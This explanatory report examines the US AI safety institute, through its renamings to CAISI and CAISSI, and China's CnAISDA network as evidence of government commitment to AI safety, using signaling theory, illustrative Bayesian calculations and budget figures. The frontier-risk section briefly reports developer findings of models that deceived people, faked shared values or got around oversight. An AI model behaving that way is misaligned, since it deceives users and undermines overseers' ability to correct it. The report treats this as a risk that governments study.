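# US and Chinese AI safety institutes as evidence of governmental commitment

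## What are the US and Chinese AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests for or works to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched one. The American institute is an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's non-regulatory agency for measurement and standards. Its Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 and is a network of eight pre-existing universities and research institutions.

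An AI safety institute is one of the few things outsiders can look at to judge how seriously a government takes the dangers of AI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) treat the launch of CnAISDA, the Chinese institute, as an important data point on Chinese thinking about AI safety. One can read the American institute the same way. Either reading depends on knowing what the institutes are, which is not obvious, because the American one has had three names in three years and the Chinese one launched with two English names and no announced director.

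### Frontier AI, its risks and how to test for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may leave the category within months. Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from such models, through either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means somebody uses a model to cause harm, for example to attack a power grid's computers or to get help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system, which can happen without a malicious user. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues judged the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing. They pointed to reports from the developers Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values or got around oversight mechanisms.

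Some AI safety institutes deal mainly with privacy violations, bias or illegal images. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The word "safety" in an institute's name is therefore weak evidence of which harms its staff study.

Most of these bodies are interested in evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Britain's institute, for instance, announced at its founding that it would test whether large language models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. To determine this, evaluators need more than a model's score on a hacking exam. They must estimate how much more novices can do with the model than without it, a difference specialists call "uplift". Cheaper evaluations put a fixed set of questions to a model, such as requests for help with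 a dangerous chemical, and count how often it gives a usable answer. Evaluators can also test a model's tendencies, such as whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think that nobody is watching.

### From Bletchley Park to "Super Intelligence"

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Days later, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on the risks of the most capable models. Britain's decision to invite China was controversial. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, Britain, the European Union and twenty-five other countries. The declaration refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. At the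 summit, the British and American governments also announced their AI safety institutes.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began inside NIST. CDO Magazine describes its work as evaluating the capabilities and risks of AI systems, developing best practices and liaising between government and industry. NIST also set up a consortium around the institute, which began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. According to The National (2026), the consortium's purpose was to support the "development and deployment of safe and trustworthy AI". In practice, the US and British institutes both tested models for offensive cyber and biological capabilities. They also researched "safety cases", a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In November 2024 the Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in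 San Francisco, with the United States as chair. The network's ten founding members did not include China.

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. That removed the policy behind the US institute but didn't close it, and its founding director resigned soon afterwards. The institute took no part in France's AI Action Summit in Paris that February, while CnAISDA introduced itself there at an official side event on February 11.

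At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was about to rename the American institute, and that an early draft of the press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged. On June 3, MeriTalk reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had a revised mandate and no "safety" in its name. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would continue to operate within the agency. The consortium had also been renamed by June 2026.

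The most recent renaming is harder to date. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's undated page about it. It was still CAISI when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, 2026. It was CAISSI by November 24, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested public comment on a draft under the new name. Between those dates, on September 29, Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the signing followed a White House summit with technology executives. The order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in every document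 that is not a statute. NIST last edited its general topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, on September 30, the day after the signing.

So the order almost certainly prompted the new name, and the change almost certainly came in the eight weeks after it. This remains an inference. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order at length but does not mention the institute.

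AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but the order uses the two-word "super intelligence" for whatever US law already meant by artificial intelligence. That legal definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including a spam filter. The new name therefore doesn't indicate that the office has started studying superhuman machines. Its stated tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.

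### An office and a network

The American institute has had three names but has stayed in the same ordinary chain of command. It is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. This is why Lutnick could rename and redirect it by announcement, and why an identifiable person is responsible for it at every level.

CnAISDA's status is less clear. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) five days before the Paris launch. It called CnAISDA in effect a consortium and found no clear indication that it was a formal government office. CnAISDA's eight members are a mixed group. Some sit under ministries, and all work under state supervision.

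| Member | What it is |
|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed institute that develops cutting-edge AI and hosts a well-known yearly conference |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); it tests AI models and helps lead the national AI industry alliance |
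| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Body under MIIT that does research for the government and runs support services for industry associations |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute of the national science academy |
| Peking University | One of China's leading universities |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Government-backed institute that supports the Chinese AI industry and also publishes safety tests |
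| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute in Shanghai; co-host of CnAISDA's launch event |
| Tsinghua University | China's foremost university for science and engineering; CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there |

CCID is an unusual member because it has little connection to AI. Its other work includes coordinating more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and providing testing services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues guess that it may be there to do the secretarial work it does for industry associations, or to represent industrial development in a group that otherwise leans toward safety. BAAI's membership is a complication for a different reason: the US Commerce Department, the parent of the American institute, has put BAAI on its Entity List of organizations subject to export restrictions.

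Canada, France and India built their institutes as networks of existing organizations, as China did, while Britain and the United States each created a new organization. CnAISDA's stated focus is catastrophic risk, which was also the focus of the earliest institutes but not of many newer ones. The document it circulated in Paris called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA serves primarily to represent China abroad. It does not test frontier models itself, though several of its members do.

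A literal translation of its Chinese name would be "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" before "development" and uses "association" instead of "network". Singer and colleagues suspect that the word order suits the audience, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They also suggest that "association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The explanation for the word order is plausible, but nobody involved has publicly confirmed it. Balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's standard themes, so a Chinese body partly involved in official policy would be likely to include both words in its name.

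The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security and appears in the terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". DigiChina points out that Chinese policy thinking about AI *anquan* has its own history, and that CAICT published a framework for it in 2018, before the international AI safety community took its present form. Depending on the context, a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection against AI systems that escape human control, against hackers or against forbidden political content.

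### How the Chinese network came about

Four people did much to create CnAISDA, and three of them work at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 Fu led the drafting of principles that AI should be safe and controllable. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms for the science ministry, which included a call to always keep AI under human control.

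The computer scientist Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk. Yao has been as blunt in China, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." The fourth, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed the 2023 statement in which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

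These views had circulated among Chinese scientists since the late 2010s without producing an institution. But after Bletchley, there were official bodies abroad whose work a Chinese institute could join. The idea of such an institute surfaced publicly at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, raised it on an AI safety panel. Several of the Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically.

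A month later the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, where it sets out economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which Singer and colleagues call the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that time. The official texts leave it unclear which harms the party meant. The goal appeared in a passage on major public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests that the drafters had large harms in mind. The official explainer, however, discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Then, in an op-ed in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, a senior official from Jiangsu Province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

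The plenum is better understood as having made frontier safety a respectable subject than as having called for an institute. Some people in China's AI policy world took it as a sign that the top leadership might regard the subject as a priority, and they acted accordingly. The decision did not mention an institute, and its phrase "supervision and regulation" describes the work of a regulator, which CnAISDA is not.

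Several Chinese groups competed to be seen as the country's AI safety institute, and websites appeared that claimed to speak for one. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and a Shanghai group with a name much like an AI safety institute's launched in July. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September. Led by Zeng, it serves the city of Beijing much as a national institute would serve a country. That month, in a speech at the United Nations, Zeng also showed a slide presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. An anonymous website with the same Chinese name as that network also dates from September. In early November, policy experts in Beijing were still saying that the government had not announced its official counterpart.

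Foreign governments that wanted to talk to China's institute did not know for certain which body that was. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) used open sources to look for government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes, and named five as the most promising. Three of them, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, are now members of CnAISDA, and a fourth, Xue's institute, belongs to it as part of Tsinghua. The fifth, the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, writes AI safety standards but is not a member.

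Because of the delay, China had no institute to enroll in the network in November 2024, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings that month. DigiChina lists explanations that observers discussed in private. The bureaucracy may have been slow, with no precedent for a body of this kind. The organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. None of these explanations has been confirmed, and more than one could be true.

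When CnAISDA appeared in Paris, it had the Chinese name from Zeng's slide, and its list of members included neither the Beijing institute nor its Shanghai rival. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because it didn't have to pick a winner among competing institutions. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch. The listed speakers included Yao, Xue and Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT. The website named ten experts but didn't give any of them a position.

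Fu Ying did not appear on the website, but explained the new body to foreigners at a side event in Paris and in an op-ed for the *South China Morning Post* the day after the launch. Fu presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the other countries' institutes, called it a "Network", though the website called it an "Association", and wrote that it was "established with government support". It is still uncertain which part of the government gave that support. The internet regulator, the science ministry and MIIT have all shaped Chinese rules on AI. Singer and colleagues think the backer may instead have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's powerful economic planning agency, which had recently taken a larger part in AI policy.

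## When does founding an institute show that a government takes a risk seriously?

Governments create offices for many reasons, so an AI safety institute shows at least that someone in power wanted one. Whether it shows more depends on what "commitment" means. It could mean that officials believe the risk is real, or that they rank it above competing aims such as growth or beating a rival. It could also mean that they have built up the staff, computers and legal authority to act, or that they have bound their successors, so that the policy outlives an election or a change of mind.

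A government can believe in a risk, have the capacity to assess it, or make binding commitments about it without doing the other two. A minister may sincerely fear that AI will escape human control and still do nothing, reasoning that another country would build it anyway. An intelligence service may become skilled at testing models for hacking ability because it wants to hack. The US institute's early testing work is evidence of belief and of some capacity. But Biden's officials had not bound anybody, since their policy rested on an executive order that Trump was free to rescind.

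Founding an institute is usually better evidence that a government believes a risk is real than that it puts safety ahead of other aims, because it rarely has to choose between them to found one. The same budget can pay for a few dozen testers and for subsidies to data centers. A government shows its priorities when these aims conflict, for example when evaluators find a dangerous capability in a leading domestic company's model and someone has to decide whether to delay the release.

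### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations have long studied how one government can tell whether another means what it says. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) explains that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when everyone knows they have a reason to bluff. Statements that are as easy to make when bluffing as when sincere are called "cheap talk". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, gives private diplomatic assurances as a standard example. It still grants them some value, because officials who stress the same goals year after year provide noisy evidence of what they want. A minister's speech about catastrophic risk at an institute's launch is the same kind of evidence.

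A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it had the concern it professes, because of the expense or commitment involved. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front that can't be recovered, for example on mobilizing troops. Or a leader can tie hands by creating a penalty for failing to follow through, typically punishment by the public at home for breaking a promise. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) credits the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was working on how America could make its threats to fight for distant interests believable.

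In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon acknowledged that this logic fails in some actual cases and listed the reason as a puzzle. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offers a partial answer. Mobilization sinks costs, because the money is spent whether or not war follows, and also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war. In a model with both effects, leaders can bluff. Most agencies also combine the two effects, so even an expensive institute could be a bluff.

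High spending is also not enough by itself, because an insincere government might find it worthwhile. Patell and Guest imagine a state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power over its rivals. If it secretly means to use that power, it has at least as much reason as a peaceful state to spend money on looking harmless until it is ready, so its spending is not evidence that it is peaceful. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) likewise includes the condition that a signal must cost enough to discourage imitators, unless the sender has committed in advance to a rule for signaling.

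Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, works out how much a state must give up to join an international body for joining to show that it is reliable. The state is either reliable or unreliable, and its partners can't tell which. A reliable state gains *b* from lasting cooperation. An unreliable one does best by joining and then cheating, which brings it *a* minus a punishment *c*. Joining lowers the state's payoff by *z*.

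- If *z* is less than *a* − *c*, both kinds of state can profit from joining, and membership reveals little.
- If *z* lies between *a* − *c* and *b*, only reliable states join.
- If *z* is more than *b*, nobody joins.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 10 and *a* − *c* is 6. An entry cost of 3 lets in the cheats, a cost of 8 keeps out only the cheats, and a cost of 12 keeps out everyone. For a rich country, announcing an AI safety institute is more like the first case than the second. A power to license every frontier model might sacrifice so much growth or military advantage that even a worried government would decline it, and in that case its absence is weak evidence of how worried the government is.

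### What an agency can cost its founders

Money is the most obvious cost. Building a laboratory is a sunk cost, while the yearly budget to run it is what Quek calls an installment cost, a fixed cost that falls due in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which has to be guarded and maintained after it is built. Some installments are practically unavoidable, but if a government could stop paying them, it needs another way to make its promise believable. Annual appropriations can lapse, so an announced five-year budget is mostly a promise until legislators vote for the later years.

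Spending a small sum may not make a government's commitment any more credible. In Quek's experiments, a low sunk cost made a signal no more credible than a free one, while a high cost made it much more credible. The same was true of installments and tied hands. Reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can partly recover by following through, were the exception. Bomb shelters are an example, because they repay their cost only if war comes. A government that bought expensive equipment useful for little besides safety testing would incur a similar cost. The experiments measured what people find credible, which is not always true, but they give reason to doubt that a token budget persuades anyone.

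Establishing an institute by statute makes it harder for a successor who dislikes it to close it, because the law has to be repealed. This protection is weaker than one might expect, since a new majority can repeal the law. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) cites earlier research showing that the US government had terminated close to 60 percent of the agencies created since 1946, and that a change of party in power sharply raised the rate. Lewis found that agencies created between 1946 and 1997 lasted longer if they were insulated from the president, for example by fixed terms for their leaders, rules on party balance, or exemption from White House budget review. Lewis's explanation is that insulated agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, and Congress seldom abolishes an agency it likes.

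An American institute is stronger evidence of commitment if the president or a cabinet secretary cannot replace its head, rename it or change its job without asking Congress. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed the US institute and changed its job by announcement. Legal protection is even weaker in a two-party parliamentary system such as Britain's, where the winning party can usually pass what it likes. The same reasoning suggests that a statute would bind the government least in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature.

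Giving an institute legal power over companies usually demands more of a government than giving it a budget. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University that has applied these ideas to AI policy, counts licensing requirements for algorithms as a sunk cost because the burden is there from the start. Companies resent such rules, and a government that believes it is in a race gives up some speed. The power also ties the government's hands, because after a disaster, an official who could have stopped a model's release and did not will have to explain why, while the head of an advisory office can say that the decision was someone else's to make.

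Finally, a government can show that it takes a risk seriously by letting its institute publish results that embarrass the country's own firms. The institute loses some of those firms' goodwill, and foreign competitors can use the results in their marketing. The report also stays on the record, where journalists and legislators can compare it with what the government did afterwards. A critical report on a foreign company's model has almost none of these drawbacks, so it is weaker evidence. Silence is harder to interpret, since CSET points out that openness for the sake of signaling conflicts with security and privacy. An institute may have good reasons to withhold a finding about biological weapons, for example.

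### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. To apply it, one multiplies the starting odds that a hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example below, the hypothesis is that a government's leaders are seriously concerned about severe risks from frontier AI, and the starting odds are even, which is a probability of 50 percent. All the numbers are invented to show the method and are not estimates for the United States or China.

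| Observation | Probability if concerned | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founds an institute | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Founds no institute | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives it power to block a model's release | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| Gives it no such power | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 45% |

Founding an institute is very weak evidence that a government takes a risk seriously, because unconcerned governments often found them too. Giving the institute the power to block the release of an AI model is strong evidence, even though most concerned governments would not do so, because an unconcerned government hardly ever would.

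The rows about absence are less intuitive. With these numbers, not having an institute is stronger evidence than having one, because nearly every government that takes the risk seriously would have one. The lack of a blocking power lowers the belief only to 45 percent. If we treat the two observations as independent, an observer who sees an institute without that power ends up at about 52 percent, almost exactly where they started.

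The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that an unconcerned government would create the blocking power with probability 0.01. Some governments want a veto over their companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as controlling political speech. If an unconcerned government of that kind would create the power with probability 0.1, the ratio falls from 20 to 2 and the belief reaches only 67 percent. The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who began at 10 percent would move to 13 percent on seeing the institute and to 69 percent on seeing the blocking power.

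It is also easy to count the same evidence twice, because governments that found an institute tend to join an international network and speak at a summit as well. If nearly every government that founds an institute joins the network, joining is almost no further evidence that a government takes the risk seriously.

Finally, each hypothesis has its own ratio. If a president created the blocking power by executive order, that would be strong evidence of belief and fairly strong evidence of priority, but almost no evidence that the president had bound a successor.

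### What rival motives predict

The 0.6 in the table reflects all the reasons a government might found an institute without being worried about the risk. Three of them deserve separate discussion: gaining international standing, helping domestic industry and imitating other states.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the classic sociological account of imitation, argues that managers often adopt departments and practices because law, professional opinion or the public treats them as proper. The organization gains legitimacy whether or not they work. Companies set up safety departments and put up No Smoking signs partly to avoid charges of negligence, and they hire economists whose analyses may go unread. Close inspection would expose the gap between these formal arrangements and the organization's actual work, so managers keep the two separate by leaving goals vague,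 avoiding collecting data on results and keeping evaluation to a minimum.

States do this too. *International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore, 1993) found that measures of need did not predict which countries set up science-policy bureaucracies. The UN agency UNESCO had taught governments that a modern state ought to have one. Congo created its national research council in 1963, when it reported having nine scientists in research jobs. Finnemore acknowledged that working mainly in UNESCO's Paris archives could bias the account toward UNESCO's influence, but domestic need still doesn't easily explain a research council for nine scientists.

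AI safety institutes also had a template. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on safety, have no regulatory powers, and were strongly influenced by the British process that led to the Bletchley summit. A government that copied this template would therefore have looked much the same at the founding whether or not it was worried about AI risk. Any difference should appear later, in the design details and especially in conduct.

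| Motive | Design one would expect | Conduct one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about severe risk | Staff and computing sized to the testing; a route from a bad result to somebody who can act on it | Tests the most capable domestic models; continues when publicity fades; bad results change decisions |
| International standing | Diplomats and famous scientists in front; material written for foreigners | Activity peaks around summits; little effect on companies at home |
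| Help for domestic industry | Voluntary agreements; standards that make products easier to sell | Harsher on foreign models than on domestic ones; drops work that delays releases |
| Imitation | Name and functions close to the foreign original, whatever the country's own needs | Appears soon after others do; vague goals, few measurable results, little outside review |

Several of the obvious clues are consistent with any of these motives. An institute may have friendly relations with AI companies because it exists to promote them, or because it needs access to unreleased models to test them. Araujo and colleagues report both that the first institutes' closeness to industry had been productive and that it might affect their impartiality. Writing standards is similarly ambiguous, because a good standard can make a product both safer and easier to export. The response to a bad test result for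 a domestic company is more revealing, because a concerned government would want officials to act on the result, while one that mainly wanted to help industry would prefer to keep it quiet.

A government's motives can also be mixed, or change over time. Meyer and Rowan write that the good faith inside ceremonial organizations is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may be the best way to get people to do their jobs. A government might found an institute because other countries had one, hire scientists who are truly worried about the risk, and have a serious testing program a few years later.

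### Where the inference can go wrong

A weak institute may reflect a weak state rather than a lack of concern. Officials who fear frontier AI may still be unable to hire engineers at government salaries or get a bill through a divided legislature. An institute's lack of strong powers is therefore weaker evidence that the government is unconcerned, but this only slightly reduces how much having such powers shows concern. Suppose a concerned government had a 0.05 probability of obtaining a blocking power, rather than 0.2. Lacking the power would then lower a 50 percent belief that the government is concerned only to 49 percent, while having it would still raise that belief to 83 percent. State weakness is a less convincing explanation where the government has shown that it can hire and legislate quickly for other purposes in the same field.

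Capacity may also be secret or belong to another part of the state. Intelligence agencies don't advertise their tests, and an existing regulator may already hold the powers that a new institute lacks. Araujo and colleagues list overlap with existing bodies among the criticisms of the first institutes. Outsiders can address the second problem by looking for capacity across the whole government, not only in the institute. Secrecy is harder to deal with. A classified testing program could reflect belief and priority, and it would certainly be capacity. However, it would do little to bind leaders through public opinion, since the public cannot punish them for abandoning a program it doesn't know about. Outsiders should therefore be more cautious about concluding that a government lacks capacity than about concluding that it hasn't bound itself in public.

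The most troublesome objection is that members of a government can disagree about a risk. An institute may exist because a few scientists and one minister wanted it while the rest of the cabinet didn't care. Even the strongest American designs can be evidence of disagreement. Lewis argues that Congress insulates an agency mainly when it expects the current president or a future one to want something else, so an institute with fixed terms and its own statute might show that Congress was worried and expected the president not to share its concern. An institute should therefore count first as evidence about the people who gave something up to create it, and only through them as evidence about the government as a whole.

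Standard signaling models assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that they can swing widely as officials come and go or change their minds, which they call the "type shift" problem. Suppose the observer became 95 percent confident that the government was concerned after seeing the blocking power, but there is a 30 percent chance that new leaders have since taken over. If the observer knows nothing about the new leaders and would put the chance that they are concerned at 50 percent, confidence that the present government is concerned falls to about 82 percent. If new leaders have certainly taken over, it falls to 50 percent, and the observer has to start again with what they do to the institute they inherited.

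## How much money and how many people does each institute have?

The US institute had a budget of $10 million a year when Trump's officials inherited it, and almost two years later it still has about that much. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, on a House hearing in July 2026, puts the institute's funding at $10 million for fiscal 2026 and for each of the two previous years. The first of those years, fiscal 2024, ran from October 2023 to September 2024 and so includes the institute's founding.

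The new administration changed the institute's name, mandate and leadership but not its appropriation. The appropriation was still the same as in the institute's first year when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes those releases as a significant jump in the ability of AI models to carry out large cyberattacks on their own.

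### Why the published totals differ

Reports give the US institute's budget as $10 million, $11 million or $15 million, depending on what they count. The $10 million figure comes from the congressional agreement for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, under which NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement and may spend "up to $10,000,000" of that through the institute. This protects funding for NIST's AI work as a whole better than funding for the institute, because NIST could spend less than $10 million there and still comply.

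The $11 million is NIST's own baseline. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), uses it as the starting point for the increase that the White House wants in fiscal 2027. The update doesn't explain the additional million, which may be other NIST money or an adjustment for rising pay.

IFP's $15 million figure includes half of a $10 million loan that the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was made before the institute became CAISI, and its purpose was narrower than CAISI's mandate. NIST was supposed to use it to test models for capabilities that could be turned to harm, and to help federal agencies adopt AI securely. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so the $15 million figure is out of date unless the loan has been extended.

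Several larger numbers also circulate, but they are proposals and estimates.

| Yearly sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress let NIST spend through the institute in fiscal 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's baseline for calculating the fiscal 2027 increase |
| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | What a House bill would authorize for each year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
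| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited institute |
| $28 million | The White House's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for an institute that could do all the work assigned to it |
| About $100 million | The need as estimated by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill |

### What Congress has done with the request for $28 million

The White House's budget for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, would give the institute about two and a half times its baseline. (IFP puts the request at $27 million, but NIST's own figure is $28 million.) The increase stands out because the same budget would cut NIST's total by 28 percent, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, leaving aside local projects that members of Congress add. The White House also proposed to end a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers.

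An administration that expands one small office while cutting the agency around it favors that office's work, but it is less clear which part of the work it favors. The first purpose Gates and Szakal list for the money is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They then list testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, studying Chinese frontier models and tracking the state of AI. A government could have made most of this request whether it cared only about beating China or was also worried about biological weapons.

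Congress has neither granted nor refused the increase. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) records that the committee approved the House bill by 32 to 28 on May 13. The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million less than in fiscal 2026. Gates and Szakal report the House figures only for whole accounts, not for the institute. If NIST had to fit the full $28 million inside the House total, the rest of its laboratory work would lose about $135 million, or 16 percent.

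The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but does not break out the institute's share. The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published on November 19, reports that the stopgap expires on December 11 and that negotiators had not settled the final amounts.

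A separate House bill would write the institute into law and authorize $20 million a year for it, which is less than the White House had requested. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in another law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with the figure still at $20 million. Obernolte had called that amount "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. The committee's Republican chairman also wanted a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said later in the session that she would have supported the amendment.

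### Is Congress or the White House the more committed?

In the final bill for fiscal 2026, Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. But the bill gave the institute no more than it had received before. For fiscal 2027, the White House has made the more ambitious proposal for the institute, while Congress has been more generous to NIST, which the institute depends on for laboratories, administrators and colleagues.

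A budget request is better evidence of commitment than a speech because the president has to rank the institute against other spending, but the White House knows that Congress may refuse the request. IFP argues that officials could also find money without waiting for new appropriations. They have discretion over about 70 percent of NIST's main research account, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses. The $17 million increase would take about 2 percent of NIST's fiscal 2026 laboratory budget, although the words "up to" in the congressional agreement might make officials wary of trying to find the money there. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, still gave the institute's allocation as $10 million a year.

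The institute's annual appropriation of $10 million is also too small to be much of a sacrifice for either branch. By IFP's calculation, the Defense Department costs about $95 million an hour, so the same money would run it for about six minutes. Quek's experiments give little reason to expect that $10 million would impress a skeptic who knows the size of the federal budget. Officials could have doubled the institute's budget without giving up anything most voters would notice. Their failure to spend more is informative because cost can't have been the main obstacle.

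Giving the institute more money would also lose the government little goodwill in the AI industry. ABC News reports that OpenAI, whose models the institute is supposed to assess, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, including the software company Workday and a software trade association, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and its AI work (ARI 2026). Their letter mentions protecting the public from harm but puts more emphasis on American innovation and competitiveness. If Congress agrees, the vote will be weak evidence that it fears severe risks, because lawmakers who don't fear them have other reasons to vote yes.

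### What the work would cost

IFP started its estimate from the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Lutnick's announcement gave the institute. IFP's researchers spoke to members of leading evaluation organizations, looked at staffing in comparable bodies, and then estimated the cost of two versions of the institute.

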